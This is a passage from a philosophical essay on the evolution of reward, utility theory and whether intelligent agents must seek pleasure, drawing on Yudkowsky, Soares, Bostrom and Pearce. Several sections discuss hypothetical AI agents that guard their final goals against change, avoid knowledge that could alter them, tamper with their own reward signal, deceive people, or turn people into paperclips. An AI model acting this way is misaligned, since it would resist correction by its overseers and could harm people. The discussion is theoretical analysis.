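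Singh and colleagues searched for good reward functions themselves, but in 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman had left the search to simulated evolution. Their simulated animals lived among plants, predators, trees and walls, and each had two small neural networks. One controlled the animal's movements and changed as the animal learned. The other rated how good the animal's situation was. Each animal inherited this second network from its parents, with occasional mutations, and the network stayed the same for life. If the rating went up after a move, the animal became more likely to make that move again in similar circumstances.

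Ackley and Littman did not report many of their settings or any statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran 4,000 simulations of each kind of animal and measured how long each population took to die out, up to a limit of 2,000 steps.

| Kind of animal | Average survival of the population (steps) |
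|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest, but only about 60 steps longer than those that could only learn. Populations that could only evolve did worse than those that moved at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps was too little time for selection. How the animals represented their behaviour mattered more than whether they evolved. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, populations that could both learn and evolve lasted 1,277 steps.

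These simulations are also weaker evidence about the origin of reward than they appear. Ackley and Littman gave their animals an evaluation network and a rule for learning from it, and evolution could adjust only the network. Singh and colleagues also started with learners that maximise reward. We can learn from the results what such learners should find rewarding, but not how often evolution would produce them.

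The simulations also don't show whether the reward would be felt. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people. Pleasure is one candidate, but Rigoli connects the reward function with wanting rather than liking, because it concerns what motivates a decision. The simulated animals would behave the same way whichever answer is right.

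### Happiness on a moving scale

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assumed in "Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness" (2007) that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest, and worked out which kind of happiness would lead to the most successful choices. Their model has two biological limits. Happiness has upper and lower bounds, and people cannot tell apart two options whose expected happiness is too similar.

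Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100, and a forager notices only differences of 5 points or more. Over its lifetime, the forager's daily yield might range from 0 to 1,000 calories. If happiness rises evenly over that range, each point stands for 10 calories, and the forager cannot tell apart two places that differ by less than 50 calories. But if everything within reach today yields between 400 and 500 calories, and the scale covers only that range, each point stands for 1 calorie, and the forager can notice a difference of 5 calories.

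On the narrow scale, a yield of 600 calories feels no better than 500, so the scale has to move up when conditions improve. In the simplest version of Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale has a single step, so people are happy if they do better than a benchmark and unhappy if they do worse. The benchmark should use any information about what is currently achievable, including a person's own past results and those of their neighbours. The model therefore explains why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others.

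In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, dissatisfaction helped learners by making them explore. In Rayo and Becker's model, a moving benchmark makes small differences easier to notice, even for someone who already knows all the options.

This benefit arises because the signal is coarse. A computer that stores values to 15 decimal places could use one fixed scale for rewards of very different sizes. The model also assumes that people choose by expected happiness, so it can explain the form happiness takes but not why happiness guides people's choices at all.

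### Pleasure, pain and the zero point

In the simulation with food and water, the best reward function gave the animal a negative reward almost all the time. This doesn't mean that evolution favours misery, because nothing in the mathematics makes zero the boundary between feeling bad and feeling good. Singh and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A learner that gets −5 for an injury and 0 otherwise faces the same problem as one that gets 95 for an injury and 100 otherwise, although the amount added can affect how quickly an animal explores.

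People do seem to feel such a boundary. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering discusses why, using an example from the computer scientist Len Schubert. Suppose engineers want a robot to learn from pleasure alone. If they give it pleasure for taking care of an injured leg, it will try to get injured, and if they give it pleasure for narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. They could instead raise every reward until even an injury counts as mildly pleasant, but if the robot still cries for help and behaves exactly as before, it is hard to say that they have removed its pain.

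The essay speculates that brains have separate systems for pleasure and pain because this saves energy. A nerve cell cannot fire at a negative rate, so a single system would have to fire steadily when nothing was happening in order to slow down for bad news. Two systems can both stay fairly quiet until something unusual happens. If this is correct, the division into pleasure and pain is partly due to how nerve cells work, and an agent made differently could use a single number for both.

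### Would selection produce a hedonist?

All these models explain why animals might have an inner signal that reflects how well things are going. An animal with such a signal may still care about food, water or its young without ever seeking the signal itself. Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection would favour parents who care about their children directly.

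Sober and Wilson compared two kinds of parent. One is a hedonist, who helps a child only because the child's distress feels bad or its safety feels good. The other has the same feelings but also wants the child to be safe for the child's own sake. Sober and Wilson thought that evolution could have produced either kind and that neither would need much more energy than the other. But they argued that the hedonist would help less reliably, because its help depends on an extra link, from the belief that the child is in trouble to the feeling, and any link can fail.

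Suppose a parent notices a child's illness nine times out of ten, and noticing causes distress nine times out of ten. A parent who acts only on distress helps in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), while one who acts as soon as they notice helps in 90%.

The second figure assumes that the direct desire never fails. If it works only nine times out of ten, a parent who relies on it alone does no better than the hedonist. But a parent with both motives fails to act on a noticed illness only when both fail. If the motives fail independently, that happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and the parent helps in 0.9 × 0.99 = 89% of cases. Most of the advantage comes from having two motives instead of one. A hedonist who felt distress at 99% of noticed illnesses would do equally well, so Sober and Wilson need to explain why selection could not have made the feeling that dependable.

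The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a similar objection in 2007. Sober and Wilson treat the hedonist's view that helping will feel best as an ordinary belief, which contrary evidence could overturn. Stich replied that minds also contain belief-like states that ordinary evidence does not affect. Optical illusions are a rough analogy, since two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. If evolution had built into parents the assumption that helping their child will feel best, hedonistic parents would help as reliably as parents who cared about the child directly.

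Stich's reply succeeds against the claim that selection must have produced genuine concern for others. But it saves hedonism by making hedonists behave almost exactly like altruists. An ordinary hedonist, like Ben in the hospital example, would take a pill that ended their own distress and left the child ill. Stich's hedonist would refuse it, because no evidence could shake the assumption that helping feels best. Such a parent gives up pleasure in the situation where a hedonist and an altruist should act differently. Selection acts on what parents do, so it gives a reason to expect parents who refuse the pill, whatever their motive.

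The same reasoning applies to other rewards. An animal that aimed at its own reward signal would take any shortcut to it, and would leave fewer descendants wherever shortcuts were common. Olds and Milner's rats, for example, neglected their young for electrical brain stimulation. But such shortcuts were rare before electrodes and purified drugs. An animal that wanted good feelings would have behaved mostly like one that wanted the things that cause them, so selection may have done little to favor one over the other.

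### How widespread valence may be

The facial reactions of rats, monkeys and human babies to tastes are good evidence that other mammals like and dislike them. The evidence is weaker for animals that aren't mammals. Sizer reports that similar dopamine circuits exist in reptiles and even in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells, and takes this as a sign that pleasure is very old. But rats with almost no dopamine still like sugar, so dopamine in a worm is better evidence of learning or pursuit than of pleasure.

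Behaviour is more informative when reflexes cannot easily explain it. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with a mild acid. They then avoided the chamber where they had felt its effects and preferred one where they had later received a local anaesthetic. Uninjured octopuses showed no preference for the anaesthetic. In a 2016 experiment from Lars Chittka's laboratory in London, bumblebees learned to associate one colour with sugar water and another with plain water. After an unexpected drop of sugar water, they flew more readily to a colour halfway between the two, as if the treat had made them more optimistic. A drug that blocks dopamine removed the effect.

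Both experiments suggest a general state that affects later choices, which is part of what valence does in people. Neither can show that the state is felt. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), by a group of scientists and philosophers, reports strong support for attributing consciousness to mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects.

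Some philosophers think consciousness began with valence. The biologist George Romanes wrote in 1883 that it is hard to imagine any form of consciousness, however dim, that does not prefer some of its states to others. A modern version of the argument works by elimination. Human experience has a sense of self, continuity over time and a single point of view, but a simple animal could apparently do without all three. That leaves sensing and evaluating as candidates for the origin of consciousness. On this view, evaluating is the better candidate because animals had to weigh what was good and bad for them before they benefited from a detailed picture of the world.

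The argument is plausible but far from conclusive. It relies on judgements about which features a very simple experience could lack, and other researchers think that sensory experience came first. It also has the same problem as the simulations, since a simple animal could weigh good against bad using a signal that it did not feel. Even if the view is right, it implies only that the earliest conscious animals had valence, not that every agent that evaluates is conscious.

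### Convergence or common descent

Whether pleasure-seeking is a convergent trait depends partly on how many times it evolved. Insects and vertebrates last shared a common ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and both learn from reward and punishment. A 2009 paper by Nakatani and colleagues, quoted on Reducing Suffering, found that crickets need a chemical called octopamine to learn from a water reward and dopamine to learn from the punishment of salt water. In mammals, dopamine is best known for signalling reward. If the two groups use different chemicals to learn from reward, they may have evolved that ability separately.

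Later research has made this contrast less clear. Experiments in 2012 showed that some dopamine neurons in fruit flies signal a sugar reward, and the bumblebees' optimistic behavior also depended on dopamine. Insects and mammals may therefore have inherited parts of one ancient system and adapted them differently.

The case for convergence is stronger for evaluation in general. *E. coli* evaluates its surroundings with proteins in a single cell, while mammals use networks of neurons. Learning from an evaluating signal also solves a problem for any animal whose surroundings change within its lifetime. Distantly related species should therefore often evolve this kind of learning independently, and the simulations suggest that their rewards would include things that don't directly affect reproduction, such as novelty and play.

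There is less reason to expect a central, felt signal that compares everything on a common scale. An animal could have separate signals for food, temperature and injury, each with its own effect on behaviour. Having to settle conflicts between needs may favour a common scale, but none of the models requires that scale to be felt. Nobody yet knows whether felt valence evolved once or several times. If octopuses, insects and mammals each evolved it separately, it would look like a convergent result of building a complex nervous system. If they inherited it from a common ancestor, or if only vertebrates have it, it could be an accident of one lineage.

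Either way, most of the tendency to seek pleasure is not unique to humans. Rats have an evaluating signal, learn from it, get tired of rewards and show signs of liking them. Treating pleasure itself as a goal may be unique to people, or to people and a few other species. To do that, an animal has to represent its own feelings as something it could have more of, and then look for ways to get them. A person can book a massage because they want to feel better next week, whereas a rat that presses a lever for sugar may enjoy the sugar very much without thinking about its own enjoyment.

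## Agents that act on preferences without pleasure

An agent without feelings can rank outcomes and act on the ranking. The most developed theory of such ranking comes from economics, where it began as a theory of pleasure.

### How utility stopped meaning pleasure

Bentham defined utility as an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". The philosopher John Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how the word's meaning later changed. The economist William Stanley Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s, but later economists used "utility" for the good itself instead of the tendency to produce it, so a person's utility came to mean how well off that person was. Francis Edgeworth thought scientists could measure it directly. Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, describes Edgeworth's hope that advances in psychology would lead to a "hedonimeter".

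Economists then found that to predict what a shopper will buy, they only need to know which goods the shopper prefers. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* outlines the standard history, in which Vilfredo Pareto began replacing amounts of utility with preference rankings around 1900 and John Hicks completed the change in 1939. Paul Samuelson went further and, according to the economist John Quiggin (2002), showed that the standard theory of consumer demand could be built without mentioning utility.

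This was a change of method. Economists had not discovered that people choose without pleasure, only that they could describe choices without measuring it.

The weight an outcome has in a person's choices can differ from the pleasure or pain it brings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call the first "decision utility" and the second, which is what Bentham meant by utility, "experienced utility". They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility but very different experienced utility.

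People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute felt more discomfort in total but remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues report that people generally choose to repeat whichever experience they remember as better, so they may choose the one with more pain.

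### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave utility numbers a precise meaning for choices that involve risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states their theorem with four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
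- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, then replacing A with B as one prize in a gamble never makes the gamble worse, whatever the other prize is.

An agent's preferences among gambles meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

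EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their probabilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok has 4.

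The theorem doesn't imply that this person would enjoy Bangkok three quarters as much as Cardiff. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*. We could square all the numbers, giving Bangkok 0.5625, and say that the person maximises the expected square root of utility. This would describe the same choices. The original scale is more convenient, but the person's choices don't make it a measure of pleasure or well-being.

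The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. He held that the numbers measure how much a person's various goals matter to them, and so how much the person benefits. Broome replies that Harsanyi was misled by the word "utility", which the theory defines only by its role in representing preferences.

The theorem therefore allows an agent to care only about its own pleasure, or only about the number of trees in Norway. It doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. A creature that followed fixed habits could meet all four conditions without representing *u*.

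Human beings often violate the conditions. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The first preference requires that:

0.34*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0)

The second requires the opposite, so no utility function fits both. One explanation is regret, because getting nothing feels worse to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. If we count the regret as part of the outcome, the preferences become consistent. An agent can thus have preferences about its feelings, but the theorem does not require it to have feelings.

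An agent also has a reason to keep its preferences consistent that doesn't depend on feelings. Suppose it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink it prefers. Starting with water, it pays for coffee, then for tea, then for water again. It now has the drink it started with and three pence less. Any agent whose preferences run in a circle can lose resources this way, whatever it wants.

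### How a planner chooses

A planner is an agent that predicts the outcomes of its actions and takes the one whose outcome it ranks highest. It works in five steps:

1. It has a model of the world, which represents the present situation and how actions change it.
2. It lists some actions it could take.
3. It uses the model to predict where each action would lead.
4. It ranks the predicted outcomes.
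5. It takes the action with the best outcome, observes what happens and starts again.

Chess engines already do this in a narrow setting. The model consists of the position on the board and the rules of chess. The engine searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. If capturing a pawn leads to a score of −6 because the opponent's best reply traps the engine's queen, and a quiet bishop move leads to +0.4 after the best reply, the engine moves the bishop.

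*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish plays better than any human without needing the prospect of a thrilling victory. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the theory behind such programs does not include pleasure or pain among its basic terms, so nobody thought it necessary to build them in. Search and scoring fully explain Stockfish's moves, and the scores rate positions on the board rather than Stockfish's own state, although this does not strictly prove that Stockfish feels nothing.

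Chess is an easy case because the rules never change and both players can see everything. A planner in the wider world has to learn its model, and will often be wrong. Suppose its goal is to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It predicts that one method will produce 100 cubes a day and another 70, but when it tries the first, it gets 40. A person might feel disappointed and avoid that method in future, whereas the planner lowers its prediction from 100 to 40, which ranks the second method first.

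Like the planner, the crow in the learning loop corrected an estimate after a surprise, but the crow was estimating how much reward to expect from a bin, while the planner estimates how many cubes a method makes. The planner needs no reward signal to correct its estimate, because the count of cubes shows that the prediction was wrong. The correction doesn't change how much the planner wants cubes.

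### Curiosity as a calculation

People often investigate because they are curious and enjoy finding out, but a planner can investigate because it expects the answer to improve its decision. Suppose it can take a guaranteed 5 units of whatever it wants, or a closed box that has a 30% chance of containing 12 units and is otherwise empty. The box is worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units on average, so a planner that has to choose without looking inside takes the 5.

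If it can look inside first, it will take the box when the box is full and the 5 when it is empty. Its expected result is now:

0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1

Looking is therefore worth 7.1 − 5 = 2.1 units, and the planner should look if doing so uses up less than that. If a full box held only 4 units, looking would be worth nothing to the planner, because it would take the 5 whatever it saw, though a curious person might still want to know what was in the box.

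The same calculation works for unreliable information, such as a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The sensor will report a full box 38% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and the box will be full in 63% of those cases. The box is then worth about 7.6 units, so the planner takes it when the sensor reports that it is full and takes the 5 units otherwise. The planner's expected result is about 6 units, compared with 5 without the sensor, so the sensor is worth about 1 unit.

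In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. This is because the agent can still make the choice it would have made without the evidence, so it cannot expect to do worse by looking.

One objection is that the most valuable discoveries are often those whose value nobody could have estimated beforehand. For example, someone might dig at an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a planner could notice that idle investigation sometimes turns up something valuable, and make a policy of it. If 2 of the last 100 odd patches hid something worth 200 units, digging is worth about 4 units on average, and the planner should dig whenever the effort required is worth less than that. The planner needs some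 experience to estimate this, but human curiosity also depends on experience, since natural selection shaped it over many generations.

Human curiosity is not especially well adapted to modern knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people find stories about Thor's anger more exciting than the mathematics of lightning, even though the mathematics is far more useful.

They treat boredom in the same way. A planner keeps trying new options as long as it expects to find an improvement large enough to justify the search. They imagine an agent that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one for the rest of time. It would understand that a human would find this boring, but it would have no reason to stop.

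The example assumes that the best recipe never changes. If it could change, a planner would have reason to keep checking, but it would not need the dissatisfaction that drove Dubey and colleagues' simulated learners.

### Why the cube-maker declines happiness

A planner might still have a reason to adopt feelings once it learned about them. If it understood how good happiness is, wouldn't it want some? Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the agent that wants only titanium cubes. Suppose it can rewrite itself to pursue happiness instead. Its reasoning would go like this:

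1. It predicts that its future self would be happy, and would not want to change back.
2. It predicts that this future self would spend some of its resources on happiness.
3. It therefore predicts fewer cubes, perhaps 700 instead of 1,000.
4. It ranks outcomes by the number of cubes, so it leaves itself as it is.

The agent correctly predicts its future happiness, but happiness does not affect how it ranks its options. Its future self would approve of the change, but the present agent decides whether to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a pill that would make people care about titanium cubes above everything else. Anyone who took it would be glad they had and would beg not to be cured, but few people would see that as a reason to take it.

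In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) agrees that agents usually have reason to keep their final goals, meaning the things they want for their own sake, but he describes exceptions. An agent may benefit from changing its goals if others can see them. For example, if a rich company supplied titanium only to happy machines, the cube-maker might do better by becoming one. Or an agent might already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. Neither case makes happiness attractive to every planner, because the first agent adopts happiness for the sake of cubes and the second had a suitable goal from the start.

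The philosopher David Pearce objects that an agent that truly understood bliss would not stay indifferent to it. The cube-maker's reasoning assumes that an agent can understand a feeling well enough to predict its effects without starting to value it.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's more general orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent agent might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

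Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, another part of their supplement. Someone who desperately needs money to feed a family could become very good at making titanium cubes for a buyer, working out how to get the metal, improve the machines and avoid delays. Another mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, without needing to feed a family or be paid. If the first mind can do these calculations, it is hard to see what would prevent the second from doing them.

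Some philosophers define rationality to include wanting sensible things. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that such a man could still be excellent at planning. He could also know exactly how much the agony would hurt. If "intelligent" has to mean "wise about what to want", the thesis may be false, but the man would be just as able to get what he wants.

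The orthogonality thesis has some modest limits. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Some designs also restrict which goals are possible. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Such restrictions are compatible with the thesis, which is only that for almost any goal, some possible agent pursues it intelligently.

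This refutes the claim that all intelligent agents seek pleasure, unless the description of the cube-maker contains a hidden contradiction. Nobody has built a general planner like it, so the case rests on theory and on narrow examples such as Stockfish. But each part of the description is well understood, and none seems to require pleasure. The thesis also allows a brilliant agent that wants only its own pleasure.

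### From possible agents to likely ones

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that pursuing happiness doesn't even seem to be common among possible minds, which is harder to support. Yudkowsky argues from the number of possible minds. If a million binary digits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and a mind fitting any one of them could disprove a claim that no mind has some property. This is a good reason to doubt claims about all minds, but it isn't evidence about which minds will exist. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because of how people produce them.

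How likely an agent is to seek pleasure therefore depends on where it comes from. Bostrom expects that an intelligent alien produced by evolution would care about things like food, injury and offspring, because those matter to evolved creatures generally. A detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives, including the tendency to seek what feels good. If engineers knew how to give an agent a precise goal, its motives would depend on the goal they chose.

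Engineers today mostly train AI systems instead of writing their goals directly, and whether trained systems such as language models come to seek reward is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Orthogonality* that any training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others. Yudkowsky also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it possible, though not the most likely outcome, that only some goals would remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. This might be because training can properly check only goals about an agent's sensory data. Training might then favour agents that care about their own inputs, which would make them closer to pleasure-seekers than the cube-maker is.

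### Quick evaluations in limited agents

Real agents don't have enough time to follow every action to its final result. A chess position typically allows about 30 moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means considering about 30⁸ sequences, or roughly 650 billion. Chess engines skip most of these, but in most games they still have to stop long before the end and estimate how good the positions they reach are.

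These estimates resemble valence in several ways. The score combines many different facts, such as a lost knight and an exposed king, into one measure of how good the position is. It is available before the engine has calculated what will happen, and it helps determine which moves the engine examines further. Valence plays a similar role in people when a plan feels wrong before they can say why.

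Limited agents also need to interrupt what they are doing. Kahneman and colleagues describe pleasure as a "go" signal that keeps an animal eating or mating, and pain as a "stop" signal that makes it take its weight off a wounded foot. A robot with its arm in a fire should pull the arm out before it finishes comparing plans. Sorg and colleagues' simulated birds needed an extra reward only when they could not plan far enough ahead, and no agent can plan that far for everything. We should therefore expect any capable agent with limited time to have fast evaluations of some kind.

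An agent's need for quick evaluations does not imply that it must feel them. Stockfish's score is a quick evaluation, and so is the signal that makes a thermostat switch off a heater. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that pain probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. More complicated animals later developed a central signal for actions to avoid repeating. Nobody knows when that signal began to hurt, or whether a signal as flexible as human pain could work without hurting.

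The agent also doesn't have to seek high evaluations. Suppose someone offered to change a chess planner's program so that every position scored +100. The planner could no longer tell good moves from bad ones, and would lose. If it ranked outcomes by games won and could understand the offer, it would refuse, because the score is useful to it only as an estimate of its chances of winning.

An agent that ranks outcomes by its own evaluation signal would accept a change that improved only the signal. Two robots could have the same damage signal and pull their arms out of a fire equally fast. A robot whose goal is a working arm will then use the signal to find and repair the damage. If the goal is only to stop the signal, cutting the wire that carries it would work as well as repairing the arm.

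## Arguments that any mind would come to seek pleasure

Pearce, who hopes to phase out involuntary suffering through biotechnology, thinks the cube-maker could not fully understand happiness and stay indifferent to it. If Pearce is right, an agent could start with any goal and still come to care about pleasure and pain once it knew enough about them. Others have argued for similar conclusions from objective moral truths, the demands of staying alive, the physics of experience and the role of evaluation in thought.

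### Whether understanding agony is enough

Pearce argued with Yudkowsky about this in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an introduction on the website LessWrong. One of its examples of a rational agent was Jane, who chooses a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was ignoring a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. In HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of these comments, Pearce compares ignoring the cow's preference to raiding a pension fund. Jill, who is tempted to spend her savings, cannot feel now how badly she will want the money when she is old, but it would be irrational to ignore that future desire. She cannot feel the preferences of other people and animals either, but Pearce thinks this is only a limit on her knowledge and doesn't make those preferences count for less.

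Yudkowsky replied that for this to be true of every mind, some fact would have to control the actions of any mind, no matter how it was built. As a counterexample, he described an agent designed like the cube-maker, except that it makes paperclips. It may need accurate models of creatures that feel pleasure and pain, but it doesn't have to rebuild itself to resemble them.

Pearce answered that learning what agony feels like would be a momentous discovery, and that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. The argument has four steps:

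1. To understand a feeling fully, a mind has to represent what it is like to have it, as well as its causes and effects.
2. Agony is disturbing by its very nature, so an accurate representation of agony is disturbing too.
3. A mind that finds something disturbing has a motive to stop or prevent it.
4. A mind that fully understood agony would therefore be moved to prevent it, and one that fully understood bliss would be moved to bring it about.

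Pearce supports the second step with cases in which a feeling distorts what someone perceives. Electrical stimulation of one part of the brain can make everything seem funny, and a person in that state might laugh while their own child drowned. The scene itself would seem funny to them, though nothing about it is. Pearce thinks a bully who enjoys a victim's panic makes a similar mistake. Panic is not enjoyable for the person feeling it, so a mind that represents it as enjoyable has misunderstood it.

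Yudkowsky's main reply is to the first step. He argued that the understanding that makes an agent powerful is the ability to work out what the world is like and predict what will happen. The paperclip-maker could know exactly how Pearce's brain represents happiness, how much Pearce wants it, and why he writes papers about how hard it is to describe. It could predict everything Pearce did without feeling happiness or sympathy. Yudkowsky added that if understanding a feeling required being motivated by it, people couldn't understand a conscious paperclip-maker without starting to make paperclips.

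Pearce doubts that this comparison works, because we know that pleasure and pain exist but have no idea what a felt attraction to paperclips would be. Another participant suggested obsessive-compulsive disorder as a rough model. Pearce also asked how a mind with both kinds of feeling would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering.

Another participant argued that a sufficiently detailed model of a suffering person would itself suffer, so part of the paperclip-maker would feel pain. One good reply was that accurate predictions don't always require a detailed copy. For example, Goodstein sequences are number sequences that usually grow enormous but always end at zero, so a program that just prints "0" gives the same final answer as one that works through every step. Another good reply was that a suffering model wouldn't affect what the agent does unless it was connected to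 the part that chooses actions.

Pearce may still be right that the paperclip-maker would lack some knowledge. It could know that a burn makes people scream without knowing that the burn hurts. But it can already predict the scream, so knowing how the burn feels would not help it make paperclips. If that knowledge might change its goal, it would even have a reason to avoid acquiring it.

Pearce's argument applies only to what he calls full-spectrum superintelligences, which know experiences from the inside. He accepts that a "narrow" superintelligence could turn people into paperclips without understanding what this meant for them. Even for full-spectrum superintelligences, the third step establishes only that they would have some motive, which other motives could outweigh. A nurse who finds a patient's pain disturbing will still clean the wound. Pearce's ideal agent also gives its own feelings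 no special weight, so it would care about everyone's pleasure and pain instead of pursuing its own pleasure.

Pearce has a more modest argument about creatures that already feel pleasure and pain. People with very different life plans risk the same addiction if they try heroin, because their opioid systems are so similar. Similarly, creatures that feel pleasure and pain might all choose to raise their normal level of happiness if they learned to rewrite their own reward circuits. Pearce thinks we know too little to rule this out, but doesn't consider it inevitable. The prediction is about the descendants of animals like us, who would share this trait by inheritance.

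### If pleasure is objectively worth pursuing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "simple picture" of pleasure as a uniform feature of experience that is obviously good in itself, and therefore attractive to whoever experiences it. Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants, would extend this attraction to any mind that can reason about pleasure. (Pearce's argument doesn't rely on moral realism.)

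Suppose it is a fact that pleasure is worth pursuing, just as it is a fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A mind far more intelligent than any human would understand prime numbers, and it would be strange if it failed to recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing. If rational agents pursue what they recognise as worth pursuing, a sufficiently intelligent agent built to make cubes would give up making cubes to pursue pleasure.

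People have done something similar. Natural selection shaped their minds for reproduction, but they have used their general ability to reason to criticise some of the instincts it gave them, such as moral judgements based on disgust. Being able to imagine a brilliant cube-maker also doesn't settle the question. We can imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but we would expect greater intelligence to make that mistake less likely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a paperclip-making AI that wanted to deceive people would have to master human moral philosophy, yet would never use it to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

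One objection is that beliefs about value may not move an agent that lacks a suitable desire. The cube-maker could conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing but use that conclusion only to predict what philosophers will write. A participant in the 2013 debate compared such an agent to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which will not swerve to avoid someone's head. Realists can reply that fully rational agents are moved by the reasons they recognize. But then an agent could excel at prediction and planning without being fully rational in this sense.

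The comparison with mathematics is also doubtful. Mistakes in arithmetic eventually lead to contradictions, which a careful reasoner can detect, but an agent that values only cubes need not contradict itself. Some realists therefore distinguish between reasoning well from one's starting points and having the right starting points. Reasoning makes a set of values more coherent, but there may be many coherent sets and no way for a reasoner to tell which is correct. Other realists believe that intelligence also lets people grasp new moral truths directly, and nobody has shown how to settle this disagreement. If they are right, a superintelligence might grasp such truths too.

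Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man's preferences are consistent but look irrational, which seems to support the realists. But he isn't missing any facts, so more knowledge or intelligence would not obviously change what he cares about.

Even a successful realist argument would need a further premise to show that any mind would seek pleasure. A moral realist might think that pleasure is only one good among several, and that knowledge or friendship is also worth pursuing for its own sake. Even if pleasure were the only good, it would presumably be good no matter who felt it, so an agent that felt nothing could recognise its value and spend its time making other beings happy.

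Ari Astra argues from evolution instead, in Qualia Computing's *Is the Orthogonality Thesis Defensible*. If a mind could have general intelligence without any experience, rich conscious experience seems wasteful, and a search as vast as evolution might have found a more efficient design without it. Perhaps, then, general intelligence requires experience. If minds ultimately care only about valence, and mistakenly think they care about other things, more intelligent minds will recognize the mistake and pursue valence deliberately.

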